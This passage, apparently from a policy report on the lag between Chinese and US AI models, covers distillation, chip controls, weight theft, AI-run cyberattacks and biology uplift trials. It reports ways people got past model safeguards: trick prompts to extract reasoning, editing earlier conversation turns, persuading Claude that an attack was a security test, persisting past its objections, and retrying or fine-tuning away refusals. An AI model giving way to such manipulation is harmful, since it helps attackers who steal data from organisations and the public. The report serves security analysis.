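| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These figures show that the practice is common, but they are a poor measure of how much anyone learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work, and kept some of the answers for training. One of those customers was apparently someone connected to the Chinese army who was analysing surveillance footage of a man in Chengdu without knowing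 that it was going to an American company.

### What the accused companies answer

The accused Chinese companies have mostly said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a widespread technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic's September report accuses SenseTime of buying stolen transcripts. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) says China's government has rejected the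 claims and promised countermeasures if Washington uses them as a pretext. It also mentions a report that an American company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

The sharpest dispute is over Moonshot's Kimi K3. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of building an internal platform to distil American models and using it on Anthropic's Fable. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 introduces itself as Claude, and reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found it did this in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but such text is all over the internet, so it doesn't show how the text got there. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims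 of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers thought the evidence lacking and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Even if Moonshot did use Fable, its answers probably shaped only the last stage of K3's training, because Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation in June and K3 came out on 16 July.

Three US security agencies take a much stronger position. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because a company can put great effort into something that helps only moderately. The advisory is also careless in places. Its list of models that DeepSeek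 had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025, more than six months after R1.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the effect of distillation has been oversold and that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. He grants that a frontier model's answers give a student model an excellent start in reasoning, especially if the developer adds them early. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese industry.

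### What a student fails to learn

A student model can learn only from the answers its teacher gives, and American companies block many of the dangerous ones. K3 does about as well as the leading American models on many general tests. But when AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to build attacks on a browser component, it scored 32.2 per cent, while the American models averaged 76.2 per cent. K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, which someone distilling those models can't do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters explain the difference, because answers copied from Claude would contain little about attacks.

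A competing explanation is that building an exploit may take long practice by trial and error, which uses a lot of computing power, so K3 might have been weak at it no matter how many answers Moonshot had collected. Anthropic also reports that its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects, because better reasoning helps across subjects. Both could be true if distillation transfers general reasoning, which partly improves these abilities, while specialised skill mostly has to come from other sources.

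Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skill directly. Its researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles and tried to collect Fable's solutions, but Fable's safeguards spoiled so many that the researchers gave up. They then collected solutions from another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. One company's filters therefore keep an ability from being copied only if its competitors' filters are about as good. It isn't clear how much Zhipu gained, since GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index.

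Distillation is less likely to transfer a model's refusals than its abilities. Developers who distill a model keep the useful answers and discard the rest, so the student model is trained on few refusals.

### What slows distillation

Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity, and stops new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation to trick the model into revealing more. Distillers adapt to such measures. One developer sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool.

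The resale of conversations is harder to stop because the original customer may have done nothing wrong. Many people in China reach Claude through unofficial resellers, some of which save the exchanges and sell them. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offers American models but none of MiniMax's. The three security agencies recommend subtly worsening the answers given to suspected distillers. That could work even if bans don't, but customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

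### Chips

Chips differ from the other routes because a developer with enough of them doesn't need to copy anyone. The size of the American advantage depends on the measure. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much to use, because so much of China's comes from American chips. Anthropic cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much if Washington tightened its controls. Tighter controls should raise the figure above 16, so the two estimates must measure different things. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

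China has trouble making its own AI chips for two reasons. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have kept it from selling them to China. AI chips also need very fast memory, and American rules have restricted its sale to China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could put Chinese-made memory into only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026. It relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest.

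Chinese developers get American chips in several ways. In 2026 they legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for games and design and fall just below the export limits. Smugglers bring in better chips. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.

Renting chips abroad is the most important route. American law restricts chip sales but has not generally stopped Chinese companies from using the chips in other countries. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the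 Senate had not passed it by May.

By December the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on how data centres abroad provide computing power to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware cites a report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, as one would expect if Chinese customers had left. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot are also consistent with this, although both companies also face better defences against distillation. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's upcoming 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. DeepSeek would therefore need about 25 of them to match one Rubin on that measure, before counting the losses from connecting so many chips.

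### From a chip gap to a delay

Chips and algorithms together give a developer its effective computing power. If a follower has 1/*k* of the leader's, and its own grows *g*-fold each year, it reaches the leader's present level after

*L* = 12 × log *k* / log *g* months.

80,000 Hours reports that computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind. If the leader has 16 times as much computing power (*k* = 16), a 13-month lag implies that the follower's effective computing power grows about 13-fold each year (*g* ≈ 13). That growth is plausible if the follower's chips multiply by four or five each year and better algorithms contribute nearly another factor of three.

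The formula is also consistent with another estimate. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that distillation closes about half the gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Quadrupling the follower's chips would reduce a 16-fold gap to a fourfold one, and the formula then gives a lag of six and a half months, the same as 80,000 Hours reports. This match may not be independent confirmation, because anyone who expects 13 months and observes six and a half will conclude that something is closing half the gap, and distillation is the obvious candidate. ChinaTalk estimates a similar saving of about seven months, but it also counts borrowed methods and cheap training materials. If those matter much, distillation alone must close less than half the gap.

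Another weakness of the calculation is that it compares whole countries. A single Chinese developer could still train one strong model by concentrating its chips on it, which would leave fewer for customers and experiments.

### Stealing the weights

Theft can eliminate the lag between leader and follower. Stolen weights are the model itself, including every ability that the developer's filters blocked. Anyone with the necessary chips can run the stolen model the same day, even if the developer has not yet released it.

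A thief could copy a set of weights as large as Kimi K3's in about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take about two weeks, and the developer would have a much better chance of noticing it.

RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A developer reaches a level if it can probably stop the corresponding attacker:

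1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and disloyal employees
4. routine operations by the most capable state hackers
5. the same states' highest-priority operations

An American developer would need at least the fourth of RAND's security levels to keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence, and the fifth if Beijing made stealing a particular model a top priority. RAND thought developers would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach the fifth level.

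In the known cases of theft, no one has obtained a frontier model. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Those files could help someone build a training cluster, but they weren't a model. Model weights have leaked in another case. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, but they were on a public forum within about a week.

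This record is only mildly reassuring. A state that had stolen a model would keep the theft quiet, and the developer might not know about it. OpenAI overlooked early signs of what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face break-in, and a foreign intelligence service would try much harder to stay hidden.

### From the follower to everyone

Once a follower publishes its model's weights, it permanently loses control over how people use the model and can't take it back if it later discovers a dangerous ability. Such late discoveries are quite likely. Pilz and colleagues point out that without rigorous testing, some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after many people have the model.

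Trained refusals stay in the published weights but protect very little, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training. An attacker may not even need to do that. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again until it complied, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits. Leaving an ability out of the training data, as Alibaba tried to do with Qwen4-Max, should last longer because there is no hidden ability for a user to recover, though a determined user could try to teach the model that ability.

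Running costs are low as well. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that the average task cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2 compared with $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6, and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro compared with $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

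An attacker who can afford many attempts can partly make up for an unreliable model. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one run out of ten. At that rate, 20 runs would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the first failure and repair the hole, which doesn't happen in AISI's simulated network, so the estimate applies better to an attacker with many careless targets than to one with a single alert target.

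### Copying an ability and reaching a new one

Distillation and theft copy the leader's abilities, so they can bring a follower level with the leader, but neither by itself produces an ability that the leader's models lack. A distiller can use several teacher models, as the American agencies say Chinese companies do, and combine the best of each in one student model. It can also train the student further by trial and error. But that further training takes chips, as does distillation on this scale. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) quotes Anthropic making this point in favour of export controls.

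A follower that wants to reach a new ability before the leader does needs its own computing power, skilled people and ideas. Some Chinese executives doubt that they have enough computing power. TheWhiteBox's *US China war guide for 2026 part two* quotes Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap with America might actually be widening.

American models can also help a follower do original work. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop practice environments for its own models and to research new designs. This help doesn't involve copying, so it would be useful even if Anthropic hid all of Claude's reasoning. As models get better at AI research, such help may come to matter more than distillation, and it is harder to distinguish from ordinary programming.

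### How much delay closing a route would buy

These controls can only delay a follower, because the computing power needed for any fixed ability keeps falling. The table gives rough figures for a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's effective computing power. The last two rows are calculated from the formula and halving times above, so they are no more reliable than those assumptions.

| What the follower loses | Time to reach the leader's present level |
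|---|---|
| Nothing | 6–7 months (the measured lag) |
| Distillation and other outside help | 13–14 months |
| That help and two-thirds of its computing power | about 18 months |
| That help and all additional chips from now on | about 32 months (range 20–56) |

80,000 Hours expects two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips at the end of 2027. Losing all of those chips at once would add only about five months to China's delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the gap and a threefold cut is small compared with 13-fold annual growth. Stopping the growth of China's computing power would add far more. Export controls therefore work mainly by limiting how many chips China adds each year, and their full effect takes a few years to show. The last row is an extreme case, since Huawei will go on making chips, but it also assumes that China keeps up with the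 best algorithms while American companies publish fewer of them.

Real attempts to close these routes let more through than the table assumes. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent after Malaysia began to require export permits, which shows that enforcement can work. But Tom's Hardware expects the latest defences against distillation to lengthen the lag only to about nine months. The best guess is that the lag will grow by two or three months in the near term, and cutting off outside help could add at most roughly six or seven.

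With a lag of nine months, a company could finish an eight-month overhaul of its network in time, but the hospital with the 24-month programme still could not. All these delays also depend on nobody stealing the American model's weights. The weights become more valuable to a thief as the model's lead grows, and a single successful theft would eliminate an 18-month lead.

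## Cyberattacks with models behind the frontier

How much a lag of several months matters is easier to check for cyberattacks than for the other dangers. Government testers have measured how well Chinese models can break into networks, and spies and criminals have already used some of those models against real targets.

### What Kimi K3 could do

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August, covers only a few tests because K3's hosting arrangements limited what they could run.

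One test was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had already used on GLM-5.2. The model starts with access to the network and has to finish the attack within 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models had done so in six or seven out of ten.

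On the other test, ExploitBench, K3 earned 32 per cent of the credit, less than half the American average. Models earn some credit for lesser results, such as crashing the program. The highest level is full code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 reached that level on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20.

### Why an average can mislead

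K3's average of 17 steps out of 32 understates its usefulness to an attacker, who can discard failed attempts and keep one that works. One of its ten attempts completed all 32 steps, and the other nine averaged about 15.

A simple probability model shows how a follower can be far behind and still succeed sometimes. If every step has the same chance *q* of success and the first failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing all 32 steps is *q*³².

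| Chance of completing each step | Average number of steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 93% | 12 | 10% |
| 96% | 18 | 27% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

K3's results fall between the second and third rows, and those of the best American models are close to the last row. A few more percentage points of reliability at each step turn an attack that works occasionally into one that usually works. Occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts.

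Real steps differ in difficulty, though, and a model that can't do one of the steps at all can't finish, however good it is at the others. Something like this may explain K3's result on ExploitBench. The average underestimated K3 on one test and overestimated it on the other.

Both results also come from small samples. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, 20 attempts would have only an 18 per cent chance of producing at least one success. No successes out of 41 makes a success rate much above 7 per cent unlikely for K3, but doesn't rule out that it can achieve full code execution.

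### From the range to a real company

Like AISI's other ranges, The Last Ones has no active defenders. Its builders also made sure there was a complete path from the first machine to the valuable data, which a real company's network might not have. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

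The range also leaves out advantages that attackers have in real campaigns, where a person can step in when the agent gets stuck, supply stolen passwords and choose among hundreds of victims. The test may therefore understate what an experienced hacker could do with K3 against a poorly defended hospital, even though it probably overstates what K3 could do alone against a well-defended bank.

### Two espionage campaigns

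In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese-linked group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 technology, finance and chemical companies and government bodies. The group succeeded in a "small number of cases", according to The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026). Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including breaking into systems and analysing what it stole. People set the objectives, reviewed the results and took the key decisions.

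That percentage measures Claude's share of the work, not how much Claude added to what the hackers could do. A skilled group might have broken into the same few organisations by hand, only more slowly. The percentage also understates the human contribution. Axios pointed out that the hackers had to trick Claude into believing it was running an ordinary security test, and that such attacks still needed human operators, special tools or ways around the safeguards.

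GTG-1002 used a leading American model, so the American lead did not delay it. But because the model was closed, its developer, Anthropic, could see what was happening. In another report on misuse, Anthropic classified 13,873 observations of malicious activity.

CrowdStrike's report of October 2026 describes a campaign that ran mainly on a Chinese model. A Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, an open-source harness for hacking agents, on 17 October. Over 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, among them foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) explains that a person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points, while the model decided which commands to run. When one approach failed,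 the agents tried another. Their techniques were familiar, but they worked much faster than a person. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a hacker at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). (Many of those commands may have achieved nothing.)

It is unclear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike's report confirms that the hackers were active inside nine organisations. The company told the news site CyberScoop that the hackers had compromised about 140, but that figure includes cases in which it has only moderate confidence.

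DeepSeek's share of the work is also uncertain, because the hackers used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify and that might have been American. Deepwatch, another security company, describes suspected Chinese state hackers who paired DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Code, using the Chinese model to reason and the American tool to act. Such a campaign is weak evidence of what a Chinese model could do alone. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google's threat researchers also caution that there is no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved.

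Vapor Panda's campaign came eleven months after Anthropic's disclosure, a longer gap than most estimates of the lag between the models themselves. Attackers may have been waiting for a good harness rather than a better Chinese model, since ARTEX came out only in July 2026. If so, the lag between models is a poor guide to when a new kind of attack will spread. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over.

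### What criminals have managed

ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the abuse, but copies continued to circulate. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) found 1,608 live control panels that anyone on the internet could reach. Ten were configured so badly that researchers could read the hackers' instructions and the agents' messages. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, dominated on those ten, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Three of the ten had American models set up. One operator switched to more permissive Chinese models after running into Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards.

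The agents did a great deal of work in these campaigns, often for little reward:

| Target | What the agents obtained | What the attacker could use |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial iPhone app services | Over 300 certificates for signing apps | 3 certificates |
| Traders in mobile-game accounts | Over 190,000 sets of login data | About 6,000 sets, estimated from a sample |
| Cryptocurrency payment services | 230 security findings | Nothing |

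Check Point calculated that the AI for the iPhone campaign cost $700 to $1,500, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents sometimes mistook a normal server reply for proof that they had stolen something. A more skilled operator might have noticed the mistake.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai who attacked some targets by hand and let an agent based on DeepSeek choose and attack others. The agent failed every time, while the hacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. The targets were different, so the results aren't a fair comparison, and Unit 42 thinks the agent failed only because of how its targets were set up. The agent also accidentally put the hacker's own files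 on the open internet, where Unit 42 found them.

This hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own online service, so DeepSeek could in principle have cut off access. OpenAI's systems refused requests in the same campaign and disabled an account that OpenAI believes was part of the campaign. Some of DeepSeek's appeal to hackers therefore comes from its loose control over its service. The company could tighten that control without falling further behind the frontier or ceasing to release its models' weights.

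American safeguards don't stop everyone either. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that the attacker behind a campaign against South Korean financial institutions used ARTEX with Claude and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. In an earlier case, one person used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and no Chinese model, to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The attacker reached 400 million records, by far the most in any of these cases, after eventually getting past Claude's repeated objections about whether the work was legitimate.

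### Who gains most

China's intelligence services had skilled hackers long before they had good AI models. Murky Panda, a Chinese-linked group CrowdStrike has followed since late 2024, was already quick to exploit newly published flaws and ones that the software's makers didn't know about. AI mainly saves such groups time. The Taiwanese company TeamT5 says that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after handing routine work to AI and using it to write malicious software, according to The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks*. They did this with models far weaker than the best American ones. TeamT5 had seen no attacks with Kimi K3 and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run, but the Chinese state could afford it if it made that a priority.

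Criminals gain more relative to what they could do before. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a 13 November alert in which the FBI said ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. The FBI also said that some intrusions gained privileged access in under three hours. That speed is probably weak evidence of what beginners can do, since Microsoft had reported the same speed for Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state.

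The price of running a model may not limit criminals for long. Amazon observed a group that stole the access keys of paying AI customers and used them to run agents that searched for more keys. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that some criminals also run models without safeguards on private systems, where their activity is harder to monitor.

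Governments with few hackers of their own should gain for the same reason criminals do, and no foreign company can take an open-weight model away from them. None of the cases above involves such a government, so this is only a reasonable expectation.

None of these campaigns came close to a catastrophe, such as mass death or the lasting loss of a country's essential services. The attackers stole data and spied. A destructive attack would also need people who understand the target equipment and are willing to break it. AI is most likely to increase the scale of attacks. A group that could once attack one hospital at a time might attack dozens at once, which would be much harder for a health service to cope with.

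### How long defence takes

Anthropic has reserved Mythos Preview for selected defenders. Ding and Anderson report that the company has also let a group of organisations test the cyber abilities of its most advanced systems in collaboration with the US government. According to The Straits Times, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 critical flaws in its first month.

Finding a software flaw protects users only once the maker has written a patch and they have installed it. Testing and installing patches is becoming the bottleneck, according to Check Point's annual report, cited in Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026). An FBI official quoted in CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* said that the speed at which flaws are discovered is forcing organisations to patch more often.

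Attackers also learn where a flaw was when its repair is published. They often have a working attack within hours of a flaw becoming public, and CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that Chinese-linked groups had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of a public demonstration. A hospital that installs updates once a month may be exposed for weeks after each repair is published, whether Chinese models are four months behind or nine. As Mythos finds more flaws, the hospital has to install urgent updates more often.

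A head start of a few months with a strong model can help defenders most against flaws that nobody has made public. Users have no patch to install for these flaws, so their best hope is that a defender finds them first. CrowdStrike (2026) counted 42 per cent more cases than a year earlier in which attackers exploited a flaw before its disclosure.

Old weaknesses can last much longer than any likely lead. When Vapor Panda attacked a Greek government body in October 2026, it used authentication keys from a 2022 copy of a staff directory. CrowdStrike thinks nobody had changed the keys since. The hackers could use them without finding a new flaw, and defenders could have replaced them without Mythos. CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* lists flaws from 2021 and 2023 among those used by another skilled Chinese group, which suggests that some victims had left them unrepaired for a long time.

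AISI put the lag in cyber ability at four to seven months, but the lag was shorter for the first success on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was only the second model to complete it, in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. K3 did so about three months later. Succeeding occasionally takes less ability than succeeding reliably, so the follower may reach a first success sooner than the average lag suggests. Three months is enough time to find many flaws and repair some widely used software, but very little time to replace equipment.

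### How much the size of the lead matters

A longer American lead would now make little difference to attacks on neglected systems. Attackers already use cheap models much less capable than the best Chinese ones, and nobody can withdraw the weights that Chinese companies have published. A lead also doesn't help against someone who gets an American model to do the work, as the Mexican attacker did. Better safeguards, and a developer that acts on the misuse it sees, would help more in such cases.

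The lead matters much more for well-maintained software, where an attacker has to find a new flaw or build a difficult exploit. K3 failed all 41 ExploitBench tasks, which suggests that followers did not yet have this ability in July, at least in the form the benchmark measures. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since reduced the offensive abilities of their newest models, which may delay followers further. Meanwhile, defenders with access to Mythos can look for the flaws first.

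Most organisations are somewhere between these cases, because they repair their systems eventually but not all at once. As an illustration, suppose the leader's model reveals a set of flaws that affects 100 machines. The owners of ten never install the repairs, and half of the remaining unrepaired machines get them every two months. The number still open to attack when the follower arrives depends on the lag:

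| Lag | Machines still open to attack |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 42 |
| 6 months | 21 |
| 9 months | 14 |
| 18 months | 10 |

Lengthening the lag from three months to six protects 21 more machines, but lengthening it from nine to 18 protects only four more. The numbers are invented, but returns will diminish this way wherever most owners install repairs within months and some never do. If the owners of five of the ten neglected machines began to install repairs at the same rate as everyone else, only nine machines would still be open after nine months, slightly fewer than if the lag were doubled to 18 months.

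## Biological weapons and models behind the frontier

A contagious disease can spread far beyond where it is released, whereas a stolen database harms the people whose records are in it. One successful biological attack could therefore be a catastrophe, even if everyone else who asked an AI model for help failed. Biology is probably the clearest case of a fixed threshold for this reason, though nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to reach it.

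### Defences that take longer than the lag

British regulators authorised the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, just under 11 months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. That was a record, and most earlier vaccines had taken many years. Developers also couldn't start until they had a virus to work on. A software company can use a frontier model to find the flaw it needs to repair, but vaccine developers can't use one to find out which disease an attacker will choose. A lead of six months or even two years in AI may therefore help very little with vaccines against a new disease.

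Other defences can start earlier. Governments can stockpile masks, and companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and customers. Screening works well only if nearly every supplier does it, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't. That probably requires legislation. In February 2026 the US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) called the most significant policy development in the field. Even after such a law passes, officials have to write the rules and companies have to follow them, and this may not happen in other countries.

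As with cyberattacks, the danger threshold depends on how strong these defences are. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai include this in their proposed rules for open-weight models. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) lists DNA checks among the measures that help a society absorb the risk. But a developer can't limit published weights to the countries that are ready for them.

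### From knowledge to a working laboratory

Besides finding information, someone making a biological weapon has to obtain materials and equipment, learn to handle them, and keep going through many failures, often without knowing what went wrong. Although the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, its biological attacks caused no confirmed deaths, and it killed people with nerve gas instead.

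The best evidence on whether AI helps with the practical part comes from a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues let 153 people with little or no laboratory experience use a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The participants received no training in laboratory techniques beyond safety. Their tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

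The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four participants with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

This result leaves open whether AI helps a novice. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. That is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group's success rate would have been 7.8 per cent, higher than the other group's. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

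AI looks more helpful on the less demanding measures. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group had more completions than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to pool all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

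The same statistical model estimated only about a 1.3-fold gain for completing all three central tasks. If 1.42-fold gains had multiplied across three steps, the total would have been almost threefold (1.42³ ≈ 2.9). AI may have helped many people past the early steps while nearly everyone still failed at the hardest ones.

The result was weak partly because the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and a beginner can't easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand movement from a video than from a paragraph. By contrast, in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a researcher at SecureBio, a non-profit that designs biological tests for AI models, reported that AI-written laboratory instructions have worked in real laboratories. But a novice still has to ask the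 right questions and carry out the answers.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. But they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might practise for years.

All the models in the trial were American, but the result may now be more relevant to Chinese models. The American government's testers judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5, which participants could use in the last weeks of the trial. Anyone can now download a model of roughly that level. The trial provides little evidence about the American models of late 2026, or about the Chinese models that will match them in 2027.

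### What Chinese models know about biology

The best-known test in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Epoch AI's *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk* notes that the test's writers aimed for practical questions whose answers aren't on the internet. In the usual format, a model must pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten, with no partial credit. Five statements allow 32 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 3 per cent of the time.

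*AIs Are Expert Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that expert virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the full test. Remler reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on the questions without images, compared with 22.6 per cent for people. R1 came out in January 2025, so a freely downloadable Chinese model was ahead of the experts on this test almost two years ago.

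Newer results come from a competitor, Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. It ran several of SecureBio's tests on 13 open models, including its own Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives text-only scores on a revised version of the virology test of 56.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, 52 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 50.5 for Kimi K3, with experts at 21.1. Because the test has changed, the difference from R1's score doesn't measure progress.

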